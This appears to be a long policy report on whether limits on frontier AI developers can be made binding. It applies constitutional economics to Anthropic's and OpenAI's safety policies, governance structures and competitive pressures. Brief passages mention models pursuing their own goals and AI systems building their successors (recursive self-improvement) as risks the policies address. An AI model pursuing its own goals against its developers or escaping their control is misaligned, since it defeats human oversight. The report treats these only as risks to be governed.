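# Durable rules or ordinary politics: how limits on frontier AI development can be made to bind

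## Rules chosen in advance and everyday political decisions

A handful of companies, which policy writers call frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Since 2023, governments, campaigners and the companies themselves have proposed many limits on what these developers may do. Some would require a company to test a model before releasing it. Others would slow development or ban anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks (legal definitions vary).

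A limit on frontier AI development can be set by an ordinary law, order or company policy, which whoever holds power next year can revise. It can also be fixed in advance and made hard to change, for instance by writing it into a constitution or a treaty. An ordinary law is usually quicker to get and easier to correct if it turns out to be a mistake. It is also easier to drop, and the people with the most reason to drop it are often the ones it restrains. This report calls the company, government or state whose conduct a rule limits the "bound party". Economists and political scientists studied this problem for decades before anyone applied it to AI, mostly in cases involving taxes, debts and kings, and their tools carry over fairly well.

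### Two levels of choice

The usual starting point is *The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962), which separates the choice of rules from the choices people make within them.

When a town council votes to resurface a street, it makes an everyday decision under a rule chosen earlier, which lets a majority of the council order repairs and bill everyone for them. In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock imagine a rule that lets any single resident order repairs at the town's expense. Each resident would weigh the benefit to their own street against their small share of the bill, and the town would spend far too much on roads. A resident can see that this rule is bad without knowing which street will need work next.

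People who would fight over a particular street can often agree on a general rule, because they don't yet know whether it will help or hurt them. Economists call this the veil of uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock thought a sensible person would accept rules that sometimes work against them, provided they expected to come out ahead overall. They admitted that this reasoning fails for a group that already holds power and expects to keep it, since such a group has no selfish reason to agree to equal rules.

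The constitutional level consists of rules that govern later decisions and are harder to change than those decisions. The ordinary level consists of laws, orders and policies that people make under the existing rules and can change by the same procedure that made them. Entrenchment is anything that makes a rule harder to repeal than a normal law, such as a requirement for a supermajority, a referendum or another party's consent.

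Constitutional rules and everyday political decisions differ by degree. An agency's internal procedure governs its daily decisions, a statute overrides the procedure, and a constitution overrides the statute, so each is constitutional relative to whatever is beneath it. Some rules govern later decisions but are barely entrenched. For example, the British Parliament can rewrite its election law with a simple majority. Buchanan and Tullock expected a rational person to want several voting rules for several kinds of decision, with the number depending on circumstances. They also saw that someone must choose the rule for choosing rules, and so on without end. They avoided this regress by assuming unanimous agreement at the highest stage. No real country has had that, so every actual constitution is partly a product of ordinary politics.

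AI companies also write "constitutions" for their models, and the shared word causes confusion. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, distinguishes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to shape one model during training, from Buchanan and Tullock's work on how people choose the rules for their own later decisions. A model's constitution does not bind the company that wrote it if the company can rewrite it whenever it likes.

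### What a voting threshold costs

To work out how hard rules should be to change, Buchanan and Tullock looked at two costs that any voting rule imposes on a person living under it.

The external cost is the harm that other people's decisions do to you. It falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, when you can veto anything that hurts you. The decision cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. It rises with the number of people who must agree, most steeply near unanimity. The book's eighth chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, explains that under majority rule, the rest of a coalition can replace a member who makes unreasonable demands with somebody from the minority. Under unanimity nobody can be replaced, so every voter can hold out for the whole gain. The best rule has the lowest sum of the two costs.

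Buchanan and Tullock drew these curves without putting numbers on them. Some invented numbers make the logic easier to follow. Let x be the share of votes needed to act. Let the external cost be 100(1 − x)² and the decision cost be 60x², in arbitrary units. The total is

100(1 − x)² + 60x²

and it is lowest where one more vote saves exactly as much external cost as it adds in decision cost. That happens when 200(1 − x) = 120x, so x = 200/320 = 0.625. A rule requiring 62.5 percent of the votes is best, at a total cost of 37.5. A simple majority costs 40, which is hardly worse. Buchanan and Tullock in fact saw nothing special about 51 percent. It was one possible threshold among many.

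The answer moves a good deal when the costs change:

| Case | Best x | Cost at best x | Cost at x = 0.5 | Cost at x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.625 | 37.5 | 40 | 40 |
| External cost tripled | 0.83 | 50 | 90 | 52.5 |
| Decision cost tripled | 0.36 | 64.3 | 70 | 107.5 |
| Both tripled | 0.625 | 112.5 | 120 | 120 |

Tripling the external cost represents decisions that can do severe or irreversible harm. Buchanan and Tullock gave the taking of property as their example and pointed to American towns where the owners of a fifth of the nearby land can block a zoning change. A person facing an irreversible loss will accept a lot of bargaining in return for something close to a veto.

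Tripling the decision cost represents a fast-moving technology, where the facts can change with every month of negotiation. The best threshold then drops below one half, which in practice means letting a smaller body, such as a regulator or a single official, act for everyone. Buchanan and Tullock noted that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered.

Frontier AI plausibly has both features, in which case the two changes cancel. The best threshold returns to 0.625, and everyone is worse off. The model alone therefore does not establish whether AI needs a supermajority or a nimble regulator. That depends on which cost has grown more.

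Now suppose leaving the matter to private choice costs 40 in the same units. Collective decisions then do better only if the threshold is between one half and three quarters. Below that range, people expect too much harm from the group's decisions, and above it, bargaining costs cancel the gain.

Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, shows that the single neat answer also requires a total-cost curve that bends upward. The curve may not do so if, for example, undecided voters become easier to persuade as more of their colleagues sign on. If both cost curves bend downward, the best rule is at one of the extremes. With end values of 100 and 60, as in the example, it would be unanimity.

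### A high threshold protects the default

The result for irreversible harm applies only when the harm would come from the group's decision, as when a legislature votes on whether to permit something dangerous. It does not apply if companies may already build whatever they like, because the legislature is then voting on whether to stop them, and the harm comes from its failure to act.

Buchanan and Tullock's framework can account for this. Their seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, treats a failure to act jointly as a cost like any other, and they counted bargains that people fail to strike among the costs of deciding. In the example, the danger from unrestricted development therefore belongs in the 60x² term and lowers the best threshold towards 0.36. If the law already forbids development and the vote is on lifting the ban, the same danger belongs in the 100(1 − x)² term and raises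 the threshold to 0.83.

In a chamber of 100 members that needs 67 votes to change anything, 34 members can block any change the other 66 want, whether the status quo is unrestricted development or a ban. The economist Anthony Downs, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Leoni on Voting and the Market*, objected more generally that any threshold above a simple majority gives each member of the minority more weight than each member of the majority. Early reviewers of *The Calculus of Consent* likewise thought the unanimity it favored would freeze the status quo. In his foreword, Robert Tollison calls that criticism shortsighted because the book inspired so much work on alternatives to majority rule. It did, but the problem remains for anyone who wants a new limit where none exists.

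In the United States the thresholds are as follows, assuming that every member votes:

| Act | House (435) | Senate (100) | Others who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 218 | 51, or 50 and the vice president | The president, by signing |
| Statute over a president's veto | 290 | 67 | Nobody |
| Treaty | No vote | 67 | The president, who ratifies it |
| Constitutional amendment | 290 | 67 | 38 of the 50 states |

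The Senate's own rules also require 60 senators to end debate on most bills. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, and 13 states can block an amendment.

A rule that is hard to adopt can still be easy to leave. Approving a treaty takes 67 senators, yet in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 arms-control agreement with the Soviet Union, without a Senate vote. An ordinary statute, however, can be durable. Repealing it takes both chambers and the president's signature, just as passing it did, and a president who likes the law can veto the repeal.

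### When keeping a promise stops paying

Amendment thresholds determine how hard it is to change a rule, but they don't prevent or punish violations by a party that leaves the rule in place.

The trouble is that a promise worth making today may not be worth keeping when the time comes. Economists call this time inconsistency. One rough test captures most of it. A party keeps a rule if

q × P + R ≥ G

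where q is the chance that somebody detects a breach, P is the penalty, R is everything else the party would lose (customers, allies, future deals), and G is what it would gain by breaking the rule. Each term is the party's own estimate at the moment of temptation.

Suppose a developer has agreed to a ceiling on the size of its training runs. The penalty for exceeding it is $400 million, the chance of detection is one in four, and the developer expects to lose another $100 million in business if it cheats. The expected cost of cheating is therefore $200 million. When the developer signs, cheating would bring in perhaps $150 million, so the promise is sincere and it holds. Two years later a rival is catching up and one oversized run would be worth $1 billion, so the developer now has a strong incentive to break the rule, even though its wording has not changed.

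A credible commitment is a promise that others can expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Deterring breaches by punishment alone would require raising the penalty to $3.6 billion. If inspectors could catch nine in ten breaches, $1 billion would be enough. This is why people debating AI limits keep returning to verification, which means outside checks on whether a party is keeping a rule.

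Heavy penalties can, however, lead parties to lobby for changing a rule, since lobbying may cost them less than breaking it. A limit therefore has to withstand both cheating and attempts to amend it.

The formula represents a government or company as a single calculating actor, but officials disagree, and some of them keep rules because they think they should.

### England after 1688

Kings who borrowed money faced this test repeatedly. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) uses one such case to explain how a ruler's promises become believable, and it is the best-known account of the subject.

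In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 from London lenders for one year at 10 percent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded a renewal. He then paid no interest for several years, while the lenders nominally agreed to one renewal after another. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 percent without asking them, and it did not repay them until 1628.

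Concern for reputation should have prevented this, since a king who cheats his lenders will struggle to borrow again. North and Weingast argue that reputation fails just when a ruler needs money most. A king fighting a war for survival cares much less about loans he might want in ten years. In the terms of the test, R shrinks when G grows.

Taking powers away from the Crown did not solve the problem. In 1641 Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, a royal court that had helped the king enforce his decrees. The old conflicts came back after a civil war, a republic and the return of the monarchy in 1660, and in 1672 the Crown defaulted on part of a debt of more than £1 million.

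The settlement that followed the revolution of 1688 lasted. Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or the terms of a loan, Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing, meaning that both parties kept to it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. They give two reasons. First, the Crown's opponents had already dethroned two kings, so a third had to take the threat of removal seriously. Second, Parliament agreed to vote enough tax to fund the government properly, which removed much of the Crown's motive for cheating and paid for the war against France that William wanted.

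Parliament might have started cheating lenders itself, but North and Weingast think several things discouraged it. Parliament represented many wealth holders. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could approve it, and the courts were independent of both. From 1694 the government also borrowed through the new Bank of England. If the government had missed an interest payment, the Bank would have had to stop payments at once, cutting off the government's own credit.

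Lenders seem to have believed in the arrangement. They lent far more at much lower interest rates, so they had probably become more confident of being repaid. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, roughly 40 percent of national output. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of that decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

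Historians dispute how much of this the 1688 revolution explains. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, reports critics who argue that the important reforms came gradually before the revolution, and that interest rates did not improve sharply after it. Cox responds by crediting a different set of constitutional reforms. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more bodies a veto makes a government's promises more believable only under certain alignments of partisan interest. A veto does not protect lenders if the people who hold it would gain from default. These criticisms weaken the interest-rate evidence more than the logic, and Stasavage's point makes the logic more exact by tying the effect of a veto to who holds it and what they want.

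### De Jasay's objection

The economist and philosopher Anthony de Jasay thought even this was too hopeful. In Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), he asked who enforces a constitution against a government that controls the police and the army. He thought constitutional limits could only cause delay, and compared them to a chastity belt whose wearer can reach the key.

De Jasay's other point was that rulers can often get past a constitutional rule without amending it. He cited an entrenched clause in South Africa that required a two-thirds majority to change certain voting rights. The clause survived challenge in the courts until the 1950s, when the government got its two-thirds by enlarging the Senate and filling it with supporters. In a milder example, the United States Senate's written rules require a supermajority to end debate, even on a proposal to change the rules,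 but in 2013 a majority of 52 senators voted to reinterpret them for most nominations without changing the text. According to a 2025 summary on the economics site Econlib, de Jasay held that a decisive coalition will get the amendment it wants, "if only through reinterpretation of existing rules." A determined majority could reinterpret a limit on superintelligence in the same way, because somebody has to decide which systems the word covers.

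De Jasay did not think supermajorities helped much. In an interview quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015), he describes a blocking minority of two people, one richer than the other. The majority can break the block by offering the poorer one a share of the richer one's money. His disagreement with Buchanan rests on different views of how people behave. Boettke and Lemke observe in *Constitutional Hopes and Post-Constitutional Fears* that Buchanan was cautiously hopeful about designing rules and gloomy about politics under them. According to *No Salvation through Constitutions* (2015), de Jasay saw no reason why people should behave better when they write constitutions than when they pass budgets.

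The political scientist Michael Munger replied to him in Cato Unbound's *Can an Omnipotent Government Make a Rock Bigger Than It Can Lift?* (2008), arguing that rulers can gain from being bound. The English king could borrow cheaply because he could not easily default, while the French king, whom nobody could stop from defaulting, had to pay more or go without loans. Munger also thought that separate bodies could hold one another to the rules, much as a nuclear launch may need three people with three keys. That partly answers the question of who enforces the constitution, since the enforcers after 1688 were creditors who wanted to be repaid.

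The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued in *Our Moral Sense and the Extensive State* (Cato Unbound, 2008) that governments also run into real resistance when their rules clearly violate what most citizens think is right, and gave the American attempts to permit torture as an example. If he is right, part of R is public disgust, and a limit that most voters care about is safer than one that only specialists understand.

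A good part of de Jasay's argument still stands. Neither reply relies on the text of a constitution to bind a government, and a paper on judicial review that Weingast co-wrote cites a finding that the median democracy lasts only sixteen years. On that paper's account, constitutions endure when the people able to overturn them choose not to. De Jasay himself allowed that governments keep limits on things they do not badly want to do. If North and Weingast are roughly right, the English government kept a limit even on something it had wanted very badly, because the settlement gave it another way to get the money. Even a rule that a majority reinterprets after five years has some value, because five years is a long delay in AI.

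### Five questions for any limit

Companies, governments and campaigners adopted or proposed a wide range of limits on frontier AI between 2023 and 2026, and the same five questions apply to each of them:

1. Who wrote the rule? Authors who already know that it will favour them are not behind any veil of uncertainty.
2. Who can change it, and how? This includes changing it by reinterpretation, and it includes what happens by default if nobody acts.
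3. Who enforces it? The answer largely fixes the chance of detection and the penalty.
4. What does the bound party gain by breaking or rewriting it?
5. What happened?

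## Companies that bind themselves: Anthropic and OpenAI

The easiest limits to change are those a company writes for itself. The company usually knows how a rule will affect it and can often rewrite the rule without asking anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made promises of this kind, and both have tried to make some of them harder to drop by giving people outside management a say in who sits on the board.

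### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from any company, in September 2023. The policy tied safeguards to what a model can do. Staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a model that has one needs stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders' office quoted that promise against the company in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

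Anthropic has revised the policy at least eight times and keeps a public log of the versions (Anthropic, 2026). The table lists the main changes through May 2026, with a rough judgment of their direction.

| Version | Effective | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept. 19, 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind, and to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Starting point |
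| 2.0 | Oct. 15, 2024 | Requires tests every six months instead of every three; no longer requires the advance definition of ASL-4 | Weaker |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs; splits the threshold for AI research in two | Somewhat stronger |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Exempts more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Feb. 24, 2026 | Makes the promise to stop depend on competitors; adds safety roadmaps and risk reports | Weaker on stopping, stronger on disclosure |
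| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it likes | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

The 2024 changes came out of a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that other rounds had omitted some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that staff needed to track compliance better. It argued for the longer interval on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That is reasonable, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would make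 the same argument.

The dropped definition of ASL-4 attracted little notice until May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) pointed out that under the 2023 promise the company should have defined ASL-4 by then. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that it did have capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had not published the "warning sign evaluations" it had also promised, which were meant to show when a model was nearing the next level. The main version history didn't mention the change, though a marked-up PDF linked from it did. This is much like de Jasay's worry that a rule can keep its name while its content changes.

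In the same month, Anthropic widened the insider exemption in its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to stop, and version 2.2 extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders generally. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* (2026), reads version 3.0 as covering insiders again, so at least one of these weakenings seems to have been temporary.

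Under versions 1 and 2, Anthropic's board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Consultation entrenched the policy only weakly, since the trustees could object to changes but not veto them.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Under the policy, which Anthropic replaced entirely two weeks after this report, crossing the threshold would have required the company to set out the most pressing risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

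Under version 3.0, Anthropic no longer promises to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) reports that the company cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would spread to other companies and then into law, but concluded that this had only partly happened. In return, it committed to publishing a roadmap of its safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report covering all its models. It also separates the steps it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

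The upcoming obligation was mostly to write a document, so it can't explain the rewrite by itself, though the timing looks bad. Competition is a more plausible reason, which would make this a textbook case of time inconsistency. Promising to pause required no sacrifice in 2023, when no model was near the dangerous thresholds, but by 2026 a pause might have lost Anthropic its place among the leading companies.

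Supporters of the change argued that nobody should have been surprised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by an Anthropic employee on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The author concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast."

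Mowshowitz is less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust* (2026). He thinks people relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them will make future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He credits Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. GovAI, an AI governance research group, narrowly favors the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but it worries that rivals will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

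Both sides have a point. The escape clause was always in the text, but it was the kind only specialists read, and Anthropic benefited from being known as the company that would stop.

Later revisions strengthened the policy in one respect. Since version 3.2, the trust can request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. Of all the revisions in the table, this one moved the most power away from management. Anthropic issued version 3.4 in July 2026. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for weapons, and new rules on which passages the company may redact.

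### The steps of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two limits that no law required. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. It also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the extra time had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's own systems.

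The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Amodei thinks models cannot yet do this without human help but may soon be able to. He proposes industry-wide legislation with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long.

A 14-day wait is mild. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model lets Anthropic's researchers work 25% faster than its predecessor did. In a 14-day wait they would lose the equivalent of 3.5 days of work at the old pace, and in a 90-day wait they would lose 22.5. The wait matters more if each model speeds up research by more, which may well happen. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

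That figure is close to the policy's threshold for AI research, which in the April 2026 version was AI doubling the overall rate of progress, though the two may not measure quite the same thing. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, the Financial Times reported that month that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

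In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top." When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such calls, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He believes a company can do more to raise its rivals' standards when it is in the lead, and he admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Amodei describes the November steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. For now, Anthropic can lengthen, shorten or abandon the wait on its own.

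### OpenAI's charter and its attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values and cared about safety, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote most of the charter.

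OpenAI's corporate structure supported its charter. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept control, and its directors had no legal duty to increase investors' profits. On paper, they could put safety ahead of everything else.

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed the board to reverse itself. Altman was back in five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The board's legal authority was never in doubt, but its members couldn't run the company without the investors and staff who opposed them. The firing was apparently not about a specific breach of the charter, so it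 tested the board's power more than the charter's promises.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, had to be satisfied that the charity was not losing out. After talks with them, OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a different one in October. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 percent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent.

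The attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to object. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee, which reports to the foundation, can order OpenAI to halt a model's release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also give notice before significantly changing its governance.

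This is the firmest arrangement either company has, because two public officials outside the company can go to court. But the foundation is a weak check on day-to-day decisions, because its board and the company's had nearly the same members when the restructuring closed. The conditions also protect the process for making safety decisions without requiring any particular level of safety, and OpenAI can still rewrite the thresholds. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI pledged to halt further development of systems it could not make safe, but reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic adopted a similar exception ten months later.

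### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

During the weekend of Altman's firing, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it gives a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect directors. Its lawyers describe the arrangement in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, hold a special class of stock, Class T, that pays nothing but lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They cannot fire the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026) explains. They would have to rely on the directors they elect to do it, and could remove those who refused.

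From the start, shareholders could alter Anthropic's trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described this as a failsafe and said the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not give the numbers. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later gave the voting thresholds, using founding documents obtained from the state of Delaware, but said its writer's concerns about the trust "all still stand in some form."

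Anthropic changed the balance again when it prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compares the seven drafts of the offering document that Anthropic filed, and notes that the first contained no special share for the founders but a later one did. This single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, however many other shares exist, and it has no expiry date. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it, and each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it. If they can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's.

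Public investors could vote unanimously against the founders and still lose, 49.9 to 50.1. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of directors, while the founders dominate general shareholder votes, including elections for the remaining seats. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote on certain special matters through a separate class of stock, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

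This arrangement protects Anthropic from Wall Street quite well. A shareholder who dislikes a costly safety delay has little chance of voting out the people who ordered it, and the company warns investors in the filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission. The arrangement protects the mission from the founders much less well. Stasavage's point about vetoes applies here, because the founders and staff can override the trust, and their shares gain or lose the most when the company speeds up or slows down. They do currently say they care a great deal about safety.

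The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. Directors would still have to follow the company's public-benefit provisions even if someone else acquired the trust's stock.

### A document its author can rewrite

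Anthropic published a revised constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, a long statement of the values and priorities it wants Claude to have. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. Andy Hall, a professor of political economy who has worked on outside oversight at Meta, responded within days in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). He found the document thoughtful but said it was not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it at any time.

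Hall applies three tests:

- Divided power. Several bodies should be able to check one another, as the consuls, senate and assemblies did in the Roman republic.
- Self-enforcement. Hall's example, like North and Weingast's, is the English settlement after 1688.
- Permanence. The limits should outlast the people who set them up. Hall's warning is Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who favored religious tolerance and a free press but built nothing that bound his successors.

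Claude's constitution fails all three. It might shape the model's conduct very effectively, but a company that wanted to misuse Claude could retrain it first. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has the same weakness, although Hall credits OpenAI for not calling it a constitution.

As a first step, he proposes that Anthropic set up an outside board of five to seven members whose only job is to prevent AI from enabling a dictatorship, whether by a company, a government or an AI system. A contract would guarantee its members access to safety tests, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. They could delay any release for 90 days pending an independent review, and employees could trigger the same delay by petition. If Anthropic would not accept that, the board could at least have the right to warn the public.

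Hall has several responses to the objection that it is pointless for a company to bind itself while its competitors stay free. He thinks a credible structure might speed a company up by attracting researchers who worry about concentrated power. The first company to accept real oversight could also embarrass the others into following. Failing that, Anthropic could promise to accept an outside body with the power to halt its work if OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, an arrangement he compares to arms control.

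Conditional promises are the most practical of these, but they make a developer's duty depend on its least cooperative rival. If each rival is 90 percent likely to accept and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 81 percent with two rivals and 59 percent with five. A condition can also remove a duty, as in Anthropic's version 3.0, where one rival's release can free the company from its promise to stop.

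Expertise is a harder problem, and Hall concedes that no outside body yet has the technical competence to evaluate frontier models. The employee petition partly solves this, because it would let the people who understand a model best stop its release. Since Hall wrote, Anthropic has also moved a little in his direction by beginning to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. METR's November finding shows that outsiders can learn something important that way. The arrangement is close to Hall's fallback, but it lacks the power to enforce, since the evaluators can report a problem but can't delay a release.

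Others doubt that a company should be able to settle these questions at all. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, objects in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026) that small groups of employees draft these documents behind closed doors and enforce them with no third-party oversight. Yet he sees an advantage in companies being able to amend them, because the public's wishes will change. This conflicts with Hall's test of permanence. The two views are compatible if people outside the company share the power to amend, which is roughly what Hall wants.

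*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including medical-device regulation and the EU's AI Act, and describes voluntary commitments by frontier developers as the weakest institutional design. One analyst assigned all the ratings, so they are best treated as an informed opinion. Rost kept the voluntary commitments in because they are the rules in operation for the most capable systems.

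### When restraint pays

"The AGI Race and Existential Risk," a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, offers an explanation other than hypocrisy for why companies warn about AI while racing to build it (summarized in UChicago Harris 2026). In its model, several firms race to build AGI, and each divides limited resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth an enormous amount, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that hits every firm, including those that dropped out.

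As more firms enter the race to build AGI, each devotes a larger share of its spending to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and disaster becomes more likely. Firms may keep racing even when they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had raced.

Here is an invented example. Two firms are already racing, and together they create a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost a third firm $5 trillion. If the third firm stays out, its expected loss is $1 trillion. If it joins, the risk rises to 24 percent, but it gets a one-in-three chance at a $1 trillion prize, provided no catastrophe happens. Its expected result is then

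(1/3 × 0.76 × $1 trillion) − (0.24 × $5 trillion) ≈ −$0.95 trillion

That is slightly better than staying out, so it joins. All three firms would have done better if none had raced.

In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. This gives a selfish company a reason to want binding limits on itself and to ask for regulation that covers everyone. The paper also finds that restricting computing power does not always help. When only a few firms compete, extra resources can improve safety, because each firm then has enough to spend on safety as well as speed. The paper sees merit in limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, and in a public project that puts safety first.

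How far the model applies to real companies depends on its assumptions. Amodei's Race to the Top contradicts the assumption of a strict trade-off between speed and safety, since he thinks a reputation for safety attracts talent, which makes a company faster. If he is right, competition does less harm than in the model. The assumption of an enormous prize for coming first is also uncertain. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic falling behind OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and retaking the lead with its next model, so no lead has yet proved decisive. A lead in AGI could be, and the leading companies are behaving as if it will be.

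The test from the previous section, q × P + R ≥ G, helps explain which promises have lasted. For Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause, P was close to zero. A California law, SB 53, now lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about eight minutes of its revenue. A developer can also legally change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

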